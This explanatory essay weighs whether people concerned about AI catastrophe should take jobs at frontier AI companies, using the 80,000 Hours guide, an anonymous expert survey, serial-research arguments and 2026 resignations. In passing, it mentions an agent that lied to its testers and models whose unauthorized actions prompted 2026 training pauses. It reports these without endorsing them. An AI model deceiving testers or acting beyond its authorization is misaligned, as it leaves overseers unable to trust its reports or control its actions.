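# Whether to take jobs that could speed up AI: fixed rules, case-by-case judgement and career stage

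## What does it mean for a job to speed up AI?

Some of the people best qualified to work on artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They fear that a system more capable than people will pursue aims nobody intended, or that someone will use one to do enormous damage. If they take a job in the field, their work may help make AI safer, but it may also bring powerful AI sooner, before anyone knows how to control it. Researchers and careers advisers have argued since at least 2018 about whether to take such jobs.

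### The terms

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a familiar example. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, also listed Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic in its August 2024 revision, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The leading companies are aiming at something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

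Timelines are estimates of how long it will take until AGI or comparably powerful AI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2050. People in this debate also say that work "shortens timelines", meaning that it makes such AI arrive sooner.

Capabilities work is research, engineering or business work that mainly makes AI systems more capable or brings more capable systems sooner. An engineer who finds a way to train the same model on half as many chips is doing capabilities work. Less obviously, a salesperson who signs up a bank as a customer is doing it too, because the bank's money helps pay for the next model. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier AI companies speed up AI in one of these ways, including roles in design, human resources and operations.

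Safety work is mainly meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A tester does safety work when they check, before release, whether a new chatbot will explain how to make a poison. So does a security specialist who stops thieves from copying a model.

One of these definitions depends on a job's effect and the other on its aim, so a single job can meet both. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark which of a model's answers they prefer and developers train the model to give more answers like those. Most researchers count this as alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. But a model that follows instructions is also a better product, which attracts customers and investors. 80,000 Hours judges that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field.

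When a job or project speeds up AI as a side effect, whatever its purpose, some researchers call that effect a capability externality. A commenter on the forum post *a note about differential technological development* cites a paper in which Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika ask safety researchers to minimize such externalities.

### Why people want more time, and why the question is hard

Nobody has yet worked out how to build AGI safely. Researchers can use the years before it arrives to look for methods, and governments can use them to prepare, so anyone who brings the date forward gives both less time. Hiring more researchers later may not make up for the lost time. *a note about differential technological development* rests on the point that some alignment research is serial, meaning one stage has to finish before the next can start, however many researchers are available.

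Speeding up AI may also have benefits, though. The world's stock of computing power may keep growing even while research slows, in which case a slowdown now could lead to a more abrupt jump later, when someone puts all that hardware to use. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. In the first version of its guide, in June 2023, 80,000 Hours considered this and several other possible benefits of moving faster. Its best guess was still that the lost time mattered more, though it acknowledged how unsure it was.

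Even someone who accepts that guess will often struggle to apply it. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a survey of experts on this question, starts from two difficulties. The first is the overlap between safety and capabilities that RLHF illustrates, which also means that work that seems to be purely about capabilities can matter for safety. For example, a system would need a lot of data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, to learn what people value from the limited evidence they can give it. A commenter on an early forum post about AI careers said he could see arguments both for and against safety researchers working on data efficiency.

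The second difficulty is that many of the ways to learn enough about AI to contribute to safety involve capabilities work. A few years at a frontier AI company can build a lot of career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts, reputation and character that let a person do more good later. Those years also carry a risk of value drift, a change in someone's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings or incentives rather than by reasons they would have endorsed beforehand. Someone worried about AI might join a company and come to think the worry is overblown, mainly because their colleagues think so.

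80,000 Hours lists other places to learn: government institutes, non-profit research groups, university labs, ordinary software jobs, and AI companies that build products without pushing the frontier. It concedes that these cannot always match a frontier company for access to the strongest models, computing power and colleagues. How much someone gives up by going elsewhere therefore depends on the person and the other jobs available to them.

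### Three norms and one job offer

Suppose a frontier AI company offers a new machine learning graduate a job on a team that makes model training cheaper. She worries about AI catastrophe and hopes to do safety work eventually. If the team halves the cost of a training run, the company can do twice as much training on the same budget. This is AGI-bottleneck work, meaning work on what most limits progress towards AGI. Making the training of large models more efficient is a standard example.

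A blanket norm forbids a whole class of jobs or projects without weighing the individual case. Under such a norm, the graduate declines the job no matter how much she would learn or who would take it in her place. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think it is never acceptable to contribute to faster AI progress while there is no plan to make it safe, and suggests that they may also favour a general pause. Anyone who adopts such a norm still has to say which class it covers. A ban on capabilities work would let the graduate join the same company's security team, while a ban on working for frontier AI companies would not.

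A default rule is a rule followed unless there is a strong, stated reason to depart from it. 80,000 Hours proposes a rule of thumb that comes close: "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". It considers this rule reasonable for as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but not always decisive. Under a default rule, the graduate turns the job down unless she has a strong reason to take it. "I would learn a lot" is a weak reason, since almost any applicant could say it. Trust in the employer might be a stronger one. In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours warned readers against work that makes training very large models more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

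Under a case-by-case norm, which tells people to weigh the expected good and harm of each job or project, she has more to consider. She would estimate how much sooner AGI might arrive because of her. That depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she declined. She would ask whether the company publishes its training methods, because competitors could then copy them. She would weigh the harm against her career capital and the odds that she later moves to safety work, lowering those odds to account for value drift.

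She might then accept the job, but that is far from certain. One expert in the survey thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, but still advises against work on AGI bottlenecks when its only benefit is to the person's learning or career. So three people with different norms could all turn this job down.

They are more likely to disagree if the company also offers a transfer to the safety team after a year on the training team. A blanket norm would still rule out the job. Under a default rule, the transfer could be a strong enough reason for an exception, particularly if the company puts it in writing. Someone who judges case by case would count the transfer as a benefit, but discount it for the chance that it never happens. That discount should probably be significant, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing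 roles to try out for other roles instead.

### What the 80,000 Hours survey can show

Much of the argument on all sides appears in that one survey. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people to summarize their thinking on whether people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought would be best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their replies in full and without names, after minor edits for clarity.

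80,000 Hours believes the eleven replies reasonably represent the range of opinion in the wider group, which seems fair. They run from near-prohibition to the view that people concerned about AI worry too much about speeding it up. They cannot show how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours chose the 22 people partly for their differences and nobody outside the organisation knows why half of them did not answer. By a rough and debatable sorting, two replies are close to a blanket norm, two to a default rule and three to case-by-case judgement, while the other four mix elements of each. One of the two strictest respondents still allows for some capabilities research if a careful team keeps it private.

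Anonymity presumably made the respondents more candid, but it also keeps readers from knowing which of them are paid by a frontier AI company or own shares in one. In its guide, 80,000 Hours discloses its own connection to Anthropic: Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in the company.

The replies also predate the industry's 2023 boom. One respondent uses attendance figures from a 2021 conference, and another writes about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model. The experts' reasoning may still hold, but their figures and forecasts need checking against later evidence.

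### How the debate has moved

By May 2018 the researcher Andrew Critch was objecting to the common advice that people who care about AI safety should go into capabilities research. *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* made an exception for very junior people who use general AI research to build their skills. The survey followed sometime before GPT-4's release, and the dispute on the forums grew sharper in 2022 and 2023. The strict side included the post about serial research and *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which appeared by April 2023 and called for overwhelming evidence before anyone speeds up AI for the sake of safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argued the opposite, that fear of shortening timelines was paralysing the people who were supposed to solve the problem. In June 2023 80,000 Hours published its guide,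 which held that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful but that many such roles, especially junior ones, would not be. It revised the guide substantially in August 2024, after a year in which OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and lost the power struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff had resigned. The revision contains the rule of thumb against work that mainly accelerates AI, and was still the latest substantial update in September 2026.

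AI has advanced in those two years. In its notes to an interview with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, recorded in April 2026, 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies are trying to get their current models to design the next ones as soon as possible. It also reports that critics of Bengio's proposed safer design think frontier systems are advancing too fast for it to catch up. AI has become part of how these companies do research, so an engineer who improves a model today may also be improving a tool that her employer will use to build the next one.

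## Why do some people say never to take such a job?

People who favour a blanket norm usually begin by arguing that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control them. Expert 3, an anonymous respondent in the 80,000 Hours survey, concludes that capabilities work under these conditions mainly hastens disaster, and that this harm far outweighs side benefits such as seeing the research up close or gaining some influence over colleagues.

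Some senior people at the companies now accept much of this. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger said this while working at Anthropic. Since someone can believe in the danger and keep the job, the case for refusing needs more than that belief.

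### Some research takes a fixed number of years

Part of the case is about lost time. Suppose, for illustration, that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years each. A field of 180 researchers would finish those in five years. A field of 1,800 would need ten years if only a tenth of them did the work properly, and only half of the time. The remaining 100 person-years are serial work, in four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four pieces at once, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

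Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, one year more than each of the four long pieces needs. If capabilities work brings AGI two years closer, all four will be a year short when it arrives. With each researcher doing one five-year piece after another, 36 people could finish the parallel work in 26 years and 45 could finish it in 24. Hiring nine more researchers would therefore make up for the lost time on the parallel work, but no amount of hiring could do so for the serial work. A project that brought AGI two years closer would be disastrous on balance even if it completed all 900 years of parallel work.

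In real research, the 25-year pieces would be work that needs new concepts, such as a theory of how minds come to have goals. Many people can study current models' behaviour in parallel, but finding the right concepts may take longer, because a field can build on slightly wrong ones for years before a new generation of researchers replaces them. People who make this argument point to episodes in mathematics and physics where this seems to have happened.

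The loss is fatal in the example partly because of the dates chosen. The field could lose two years and still finish if AGI were 40 years away, and would fail either way if it were ten years away. Losing two years makes the difference only if AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thought every date between 5 and 45 years from now equally likely would put the chance of that at 2 in 40, or 5 percent. That is still a terrible risk, but no ordinary engineer brings AGI forward by two years, and the risk shrinks with the time lost.

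The argument also assumes that some indispensable research problem will take longer to solve than the time left, that somebody is already working on it, and that they can make progress before advanced systems exist. If nobody is working on it, bringing AGI forward by a year does little harm, because nobody would have used the year. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* rejects the claim that alignment is serial while capabilities research is parallel, and complains that its proponent hasn't really argued for it. The complaint seems fair, since a toy model that assumes 25-year problems isn't evidence that such problems exist.

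### Does safety research need more capable systems first?

The usual reply is that researchers need to work with powerful AI before they can make it safe. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space. OpenAI applies a version of this idea through iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, learns from the problems and fixes them in the next one.

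Expert 3 accepts part of the reply and gives an example of what it leaves out. Suppose humanity has five years between the first AGI and the moment someone destroys the world with one, and a certain problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years before the first AGI to solve the other half. Anyone who speeds up AI reduces the time they have for that earlier work.

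In the same example, though, a year of research after AGI is worth two years before it, so giving up one year now would be worthwhile if it gained more than half a year later. Another commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* thinks trades of roughly this kind occur, because faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. The commenter guesses that making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer. If later years are twice as useful, the gain and the loss cancel out. Even this commenter suspects that by 2023 faster progress did more harm than good.

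People who say never to take such a job doubt that anyone would get those useful later years. By the time one careful company stops, others may have made the same discoveries, or thieves may have stolen them. Companies can also change their minds about stopping. Anthropic once promised to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, but The Straits Times reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that the company had removed the pledge.

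In a newer, more ambitious version of the reply, more powerful models would themselves work out how to make later models safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for this, according to Nolan. If a model could do 25 years of conceptual research in one year, the serial argument would be much weaker. AI may be able to do hard conceptual work, since OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models in September 2026. But nobody yet has a way to check a plan for aligning superintelligence that is comparable to how mathematicians check a proof, and the plan would come from a system whose own alignment was in doubt.

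Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned that month partly over this gamble. According to *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026), he wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the hope that Coxon criticises, but he also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured slowing down.

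### Many small accelerations

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, written by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher justified their work by saying it brings AGI only hours closer. If 365 people each bring AGI forward by one day, together they bring it forward by a year.

That is a good reason not to dismiss a single day, but it doesn't yet justify a blanket norm, because the benefits add up too. Each person should refuse if their day does more harm than their job does good, and having 364 others in the same position doesn't change that comparison.

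The combined effect of people's choices matters more when a group has an effect that no member has alone. A company that loses one engineer can hire the next applicant, but a company that loses 300 at once may run out of good applicants. The argument is therefore more persuasive when addressed to careers advisers, professors and others whose advice many people follow than to a single graduate, who decides only for themselves.

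The Conjecture post also argues that a small step taken early has a large effect later. In its graph, progress grows exponentially, and a slight upward shift today brings "lethal" AGI much sooner. Commenters pointed out that the supposedly slight shift was about a doubling of all progress so far. If capability doubles every year, a realistic shift, such as a discovery that raises capability by 1 percent, brings AGI only about five days sooner, however early the discovery comes.

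In reply, one of the post's defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which then grows by 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if all other investment in AI grew at the same rate, the extra money would still be the same share of the total. Compounding matters only if the discovery raises the growth rate, for instance by drawing in investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

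The post's example of such a discovery is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the post, a small group of people around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Companies then began training models to reason this way, which made the models more capable and more impressive to investors. One commenter counters that the technique caught on roughly when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay hardly mattered. The claim about compounding remains unproven. Another commenter, from the research group AI Impacts, describes a preliminary check of past technologies, which found no sign that a large advance changed the later rate of progress, though the data were limited and the statistics informal.

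A few people may each have a large enough effect to matter even without adding in anyone else's. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks that top researchers and engineers account for a large share of progress on their own, and says that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because the choice speeds up safety and slows capabilities. The impact doubles only if the company can't find someone equally good and the person is about as useful in safety. Those conditions are plausible for a star researcher but much less so for an average applicant.

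### Why the norm can cover safety jobs too

Some people extend the norm to every job at a frontier AI company, including those on safety teams. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells people who already work at such companies to "wake up and quit".

People who hold this view argue that most safety work at these companies either helps them build the next model or gives them an excuse to build it, while the hardest problems stay unsolved. RLHF is the familiar example. Scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI, relies on building systems at least as good as human researchers before anyone has aligned them. Tests for dangerous abilities can become targets for developers who want a more capable product. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, might suggest ways to make the model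 more efficient.

The evidence is weaker for interpretability than for RLHF. Sceptics have asked for one major advance that interpretability research decisively influenced, and the example they got was Hyena, a model design meant to handle longer texts. Hyena's inventors cited interpretability papers, but that doesn't show that the design depended on them.

There is also the practical objection that if every safety researcher leaves, nobody inside a company will be there to apply what outsiders discover. Defenders of the norm answer that ordinary engineers could follow a published method. They probably could if the method were complete and easy to use, but they would have more trouble with today's partial, fiddly methods. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan.

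The most prominent recent appeal, which is milder, came in October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio told researchers in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that company safety efforts were not slowing the race enough. He thinks those efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because only it would behave well, since he thinks none of them is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing towards.

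Yet Bengio says he doesn't judge those who stay, and he grants that they have "real reasons to continue", chiefly access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, and says in the letter that it needs staff. That gives him an interest in persuading them to move, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### What public refusal might achieve

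Expert 3 also thinks that if conscientious people all refused capabilities work until there was a better plan for alignment, their refusal would be good for the culture around them. In this view, anyone who takes such a job undermines that effect.

Elmore is more worried about silence. She argues that people who work for the companies, or hope to, speak less about the danger. Some have signed non-disclosure agreements, while others want to stay employable or defer to friends who work there. A commenter asked her what would happen if effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, left the companies in large numbers. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the companies, but she thought the movement would become clearer and more effective outside them.

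She may be underrating the effect on the companies. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that these companies are scared their staff will decide the company is the bad guy, because that would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If so, a reputation for recklessness could slow a company down even when it can fill any single vacancy. But Wiblin wants staff to object loudly from inside, and only sometimes to quit.

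When Coxon resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed parts of what he had written while still working at Anthropic, which suggests that working there doesn't always keep people silent. People listened to Coxon because he had spent three years at the two companies. If he had followed a blanket norm from the start and turned those jobs down, hardly anyone would have heard about it.

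Attention hasn't stopped the race, either. NDTV lists several earlier departures, including those of Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic did take steps to pause training in the summer of 2026, while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern among employees, more than 1,300 of whom had signed a letter in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI progress, but doesn't ask anyone to resign. So the clearest example of staff influence that year came at least partly from people who had kept their jobs.

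A group refusal might achieve more than scattered ones. *Do you work at an AI lab?* is a short post asking company staff to quit. One commenter replied that less worried people would replace those who left, and suggested staying until many workers could press for a pause together. The post's supporters wanted an immediate strike and expected the publicity to protect the strikers from being fired. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would walk out only if a stated condition was met. Its survey would also ask researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns, and the answers could be useful even if the walkout never happened.

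Blaming individuals is a riskier tactic. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, even though he thought such companies had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that Elmore publicly responded with one word, "Sellout". Harsh words might deter future applicants, but a commenter on the post asking staff to quit warned that people resent being told they secretly know they are wrong, particularly when that isn't true.

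### How many exceptions can a blanket norm have?

Few of these authors forbid everything that might speed up AI. They also forbid different things:

| Source | What it opposes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | Advancing capabilities | Private work by a careful team, especially where progress on alignment requires it |
| Expert 5 | Publishing advances, opening models or code, attracting people and money to the field | Jobs at companies that stay behind the frontier and keep their research closed |
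| Expert 9 | Speeding up AI to help "friendly" companies or to study stronger models | Jobs on teams that care about alignment, even at companies that others criticise |
| *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* | Speeding up public progress towards AGI | Cases with overwhelming evidence in their favour |
| Elmore | Any job at a frontier AI company | Work elsewhere |
| Bengio | Staying at a frontier AI company, for people who put safety first | Building AI at a non-profit such as LawZero |

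A blanket norm can have an exception if people can apply it without weighing the good and harm of the particular job. Elmore's rule meets this condition because anyone can check whether an employer is a frontier AI company. Most of Expert 5's rule meets it too. The expert writes, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," and advises applicants to get a clear statement that the company's research will always stay closed.

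Expert 3's exception for private research is much harder to apply. The team has to understand the danger, be able to hold back an unsafe system, and notice when a system is unsafe, which the expert considers the most difficult part. If several teams wrongly think they qualify, the most overconfident one can still cause the catastrophe. Teams also tend to promise secrecy later while publishing enough now for others to follow. Even if a discovery is kept from competitors, the employer can put it straight into its next model. Expert 3 ends with a rule of thumb that is closer to a default than a ban: don't advance capabilities, and if you must, do it in private.

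The exception for advances inseparable from alignment research has a similar weakness. Its supporters want to stop people who advance AI capabilities for their own sake, but not people who do so as a side effect they regret. Critics reply that almost anyone at a frontier company can describe their contribution to capabilities as a regretted side effect. Expert 3 tries to narrow the exception to the most serial parts of alignment research, but concedes that few people can tell which parts those are.

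Building products with existing AI looks safer, and some people on the strict side recommend it to engineers who can't find a safety job, though they exclude interface and infrastructure work for frontier companies. But a start-up that builds on OpenAI's models pays OpenAI to use them, which helps fund the next model. Someone who takes the norm seriously has to decide how indirect a contribution it still rules out.

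Everyone in the table would probably tell the graduate to refuse the offer to make model training cheaper. They would disagree about a safety job at the same company. Elmore would still tell her to refuse, while Expert 9 would want to know which team it was.

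## Why do others judge each job separately?

People who favour a case-by-case norm would also ask about the team and many other things, even when a job clearly counts as capabilities work. They think jobs with the same label differ so much in their effects that an applicant learns very little from the label.

Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey gives the most detailed argument for judging each job separately. The expert agrees that capabilities work is probably harmful on average, because it brings AGI closer, but considers this so oversimplified that it is barely useful even as a rough guide. The expert would instead ask six questions about each project.

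### Six questions about a project

One question is how much sooner the project will make AGI arrive. Suppose two engineers at the same company make training cheaper. One designs a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model as it learns, and any large model can train in half as many steps. The other rewrites code so that one model trains faster on one kind of chip. Both are doing AGI-bottleneck work, but people will still be using the optimizer in five years, while the code becomes useless when the company replaces those chips. The second engineer's work speeds up AGI even less if competitors are already writing much the same code.

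80,000 Hours draws similar distinctions between kinds of capabilities work. It thinks making models larger, with more data and computing power, speeds up AI the most, while fine-tuning a finished model or building applications has a less direct effect. That ranking dates from August 2024 and is probably less accurate now, because companies have made models much more capable by giving them further training in reasoning after the main run. Expert 4 in the survey also lists a benefit of reaching AGI earlier, which is that fewer groups would be building it at the critical time.

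A project can also speed up AI through what it leads other people to do. Suppose a company builds an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and releases a video of it running an online shop at a profit. Rival companies rush to fund their own agents. Another group builds an equally capable agent but publishes a report on how the agent lied to its testers, and some readers take up alignment research. Expert 6 thinks how a project is presented may affect other people's responses in this way. The group can't fully control those responses, though, because an investor might read the same report and mainly notice how capable the agent is.

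Expert 6 also asks about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI improves around the time it reaches AGI. Suppose companies spend $1 billion on their largest training runs today and would spend $100 billion once AGI looked close. Spending could then quickly rise a hundredfold, and models might improve abruptly. If companies spend $10 billion on a run now, only a tenfold rise is left for later. AGI may arrive sooner, but people have longer with systems that are nearly as capable, so researchers can run realistic tests and institutions have time to adapt. An engineer who invents a much more efficient training method just before AGI makes takeoff faster, because companies can immediately use the method on all the chips they own.

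The hardware-overhang argument has the same structure but concerns the world's stock of chips instead of spending. In *All of 307th's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous forum writer 307th hopes that people will work out how to build AGI well before they have enough computing power to do it, since they could then experiment on weaker systems. The main objection is that AI companies' demand for chips leads manufacturers to expand production, so faster progress can add to the stock that it is meant to use up. Likewise, in the spending example, if the $10 billion run impresses investors so much that companies would later spend $1 trillion, a hundredfold rise is possible again.

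OpenAI has used a version of the argument to defend developing and releasing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meanwhile pursuing large ventures to produce more computing power, which would make an overhang worse. It says this casts doubt on Altman's sincerity but doesn't refute the argument. But the argument works best for research that neither produces chips nor attracts money to buy them, and few jobs at a frontier AI company fit that description. Expert 6 adds that the benefit is limited anyway, because some alignment research doesn't need the most capable models and the field is growing even without them.

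Jobs also differ in whether they make AI more likely to pursue aims that nobody intended. Expert 6 gives aligning large language models as an example of work that doesn't. Training an existing model to follow instructions makes it more useful but adds little to its understanding of the world, which many researchers see as a main source of the danger. That understanding grows a great deal when developers train a larger model on more data. Expert 6 expects instruction training to reduce risk directly, since people can use a helpful model for alignment research or to compete with misaligned systems. The two kinds of work are harder to separate inside a company, as RLHF shows.

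Some alignment research has to wait for better models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. This method is of little use until the systems can argue well. Someone who improves a model's ability to follow long arguments might therefore help alignment researchers, while someone who makes a video generator faster almost certainly wouldn't. But Expert 6 acknowledges that a lot of AGI-bottleneck work may also lead to models that can assist with alignment research. The same project may therefore look terrible for its effect on timelines but excellent for alignment research.

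Finally, Expert 6 asks how people will use the work and whom they will tell. One team might post a new training method online with all its code, while another might use the same method only to build a model for alignment experiments and keep the method secret. Expert 6 thinks secrecy can sometimes remove the harm entirely but is unreliable, since an employee may leave for a competitor or a manager may change the policy. Secrecy also prevents other alignment researchers from using the method.

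Expert 6 offers no formula for combining the answers, and says the result depends on difficult judgements, such as how much experimental alignment research is worth compared with theory. The expert thinks work on AGI bottlenecks is probably harmful on balance if it becomes public, though not obviously so. Someone who judges each job separately can therefore still refuse many of them.

Judging each job separately leads to approval more often when a project aims at alignment and only incidentally addresses a bottleneck in AI progress. Expert 6 recommends discussing such a project with other people before starting, and expects most of these discussions to end in favour, because one project that isn't trying to speed up AI contributes very little to its progress compared with the many that are. Work only loosely connected to AGI, such as machine learning theory, needs less scrutiny.

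These questions suit a researcher choosing a project better than someone choosing an employer. The graduate offered a job making training cheaper may not learn what her team is really working on until she joins. Even then, she won't decide what the company publishes or how much it spends on the next model.

### Is the line too blurred to use?

Expert 8 doubts that anyone can separate safety work from capabilities work reliably enough to base decisions on the distinction. Interpretability research may advance both, and so may work on robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working properly when conditions change. Even work that improves only safety can backfire if it hides signs of a deeper problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have considered too risky.

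The expert also thinks that researchers are bad at predicting what will matter. A few years before the survey, they mostly regarded interpretability and the alignment of existing models as marginal to the most extreme risks. By the time of the survey, many considered both good long-term bets. Expert 8 expects the same to happen with other areas that now look like capabilities work, such as continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. On this view, people who worry about AI should spread out across many areas, and they need not fear adding much to capabilities, because companies already spend billions of dollars on that work.

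Expert 2 makes a narrower argument about amplification, in which a person works with copies of a model on questions too hard for either alone, and developers then train the model on the results. Amplification is closely tied to capabilities, but Expert 2 thinks, without much confidence, that a complete solution to alignment will need research that mixes safety and capabilities in this way. If so, a community that does only the purest safety work will leave part of the problem unsolved.

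Although the line between capabilities and safety work is blurred, some jobs clearly fall on one side. Raising money for the next training run is capabilities work, and stopping thieves from copying a model is safety work. Expert 1 doesn't think capabilities work is obviously harmful, but advises against fundraising for an AI company or creating hype about its results unless the applicant really supports the company. Such jobs do a lot for capabilities and teach few skills useful in safety work.

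Expert 9 adds that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. If that is right, someone who takes an ordinary capabilities job hoping it will turn out to matter for safety will usually be disappointed. Expert 8's history doesn't show otherwise, because it covers only the areas that safety researchers came to value.

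Most of Expert 8's examples also lie in the middle. A strict person could accept work on robustness and interpretability and still object to making large models cheaper to train. Expert 8 still wants philanthropic funders and the companies to consider the distinction, which would be odd advice if it had no clear cases. The unclear boundary is a good reason to judge mixed research project by project, but it has little bearing on a job in sales or security.

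### The 80,000 Hours position

The advice from 80,000 Hours relies on the clear cases. It starts from the default rule against work that mainly speeds up AI, and then treats different jobs at the same company very differently:

| Type of role | Advice | What the applicant still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Information security, such as protecting models from theft | Probably beneficial however responsible the company is | Mainly whether they would be good at it |
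| Technical safety research and engineering | Some of these are among the best jobs available | Whether this research reduces risk more than it speeds up AI |
| Governance research, advocacy, and policies for releasing models safely | Often useful | Whether the company is shaping the rules to suit itself |
| Building more capable models, and most business roles | Steer clear, with an exception for companies that deserve great trust | Whether this company does |

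80,000 Hours names the roles in the first three rows because they target particular dangers. Someone who prevents the theft of a model can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. A marketing manager's work mainly helps the company succeed, so it does good only if the company's success does good.

80,000 Hours thinks a responsible AI company could help by testing its models for dangerous abilities and warning everyone else about what it found, or by showing competitors how to be careful. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models. This seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. If a company did enough of this, people in its other jobs, such as sales, would be helping too.

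The result is a mixed norm, with a general rule as the default. An applicant can apply the exception for security by checking what the job is, much as they would with an exception to a blanket norm. The exception for trusted companies requires difficult case-by-case judgement. Safety research falls somewhere between the two, because experts disagree about which alignment research has reduced risk.

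The exception for trusted companies is the easiest to abuse. Companies tend to hire people who believe in their decisions, so an applicant who asks the staff whether the company is good for the world will probably hear that it is. 80,000 Hours recommends looking for actions that require sacrifice, such as spending a lot of money, instead of relying on statements. For example, OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, but the team reportedly never got it. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 after several senior members resigned.

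### Should a job board list these posts?

80,000 Hours also runs a job board. In February 2024 it was still defending listing even some non-safety jobs at frontier AI companies, because it thought they were good career steps for some readers. That July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the board should stop listing any jobs at OpenAI.

Raemon, a forum user, thought it might make sense for some individuals to work at OpenAI. To do any good there, though, they would need to keep their own judgement among colleagues who disagreed with them, and to tell research that reduces the worst risks from research that mostly improves the next product. Job boards don't select for those abilities. Raemon also thought OpenAI no longer deserved any trust, because it had broken its promise about computing power and had got departing staff to sign agreements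 not to criticise it.

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer. After the news about OpenAI that spring, the board had restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the company's advertised jobs. Barnes said he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities. But even a reckless company wants to keep its models from leaking, and the world is safer if they don't. He also thought safety research there was worth doing even if the researchers had little power.

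Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job. OpenAI had advertised for an alignment researcher who wanted to push the frontiers of what language models can do, and Raemon thought there was a 60 percent chance that this was really a capabilities job. Barnes relied more on OpenAI's description of the team, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie. He said he might stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. Those are reasonable tests, but someone hired through the board could do capabilities work for about a year before the team failed the first one.

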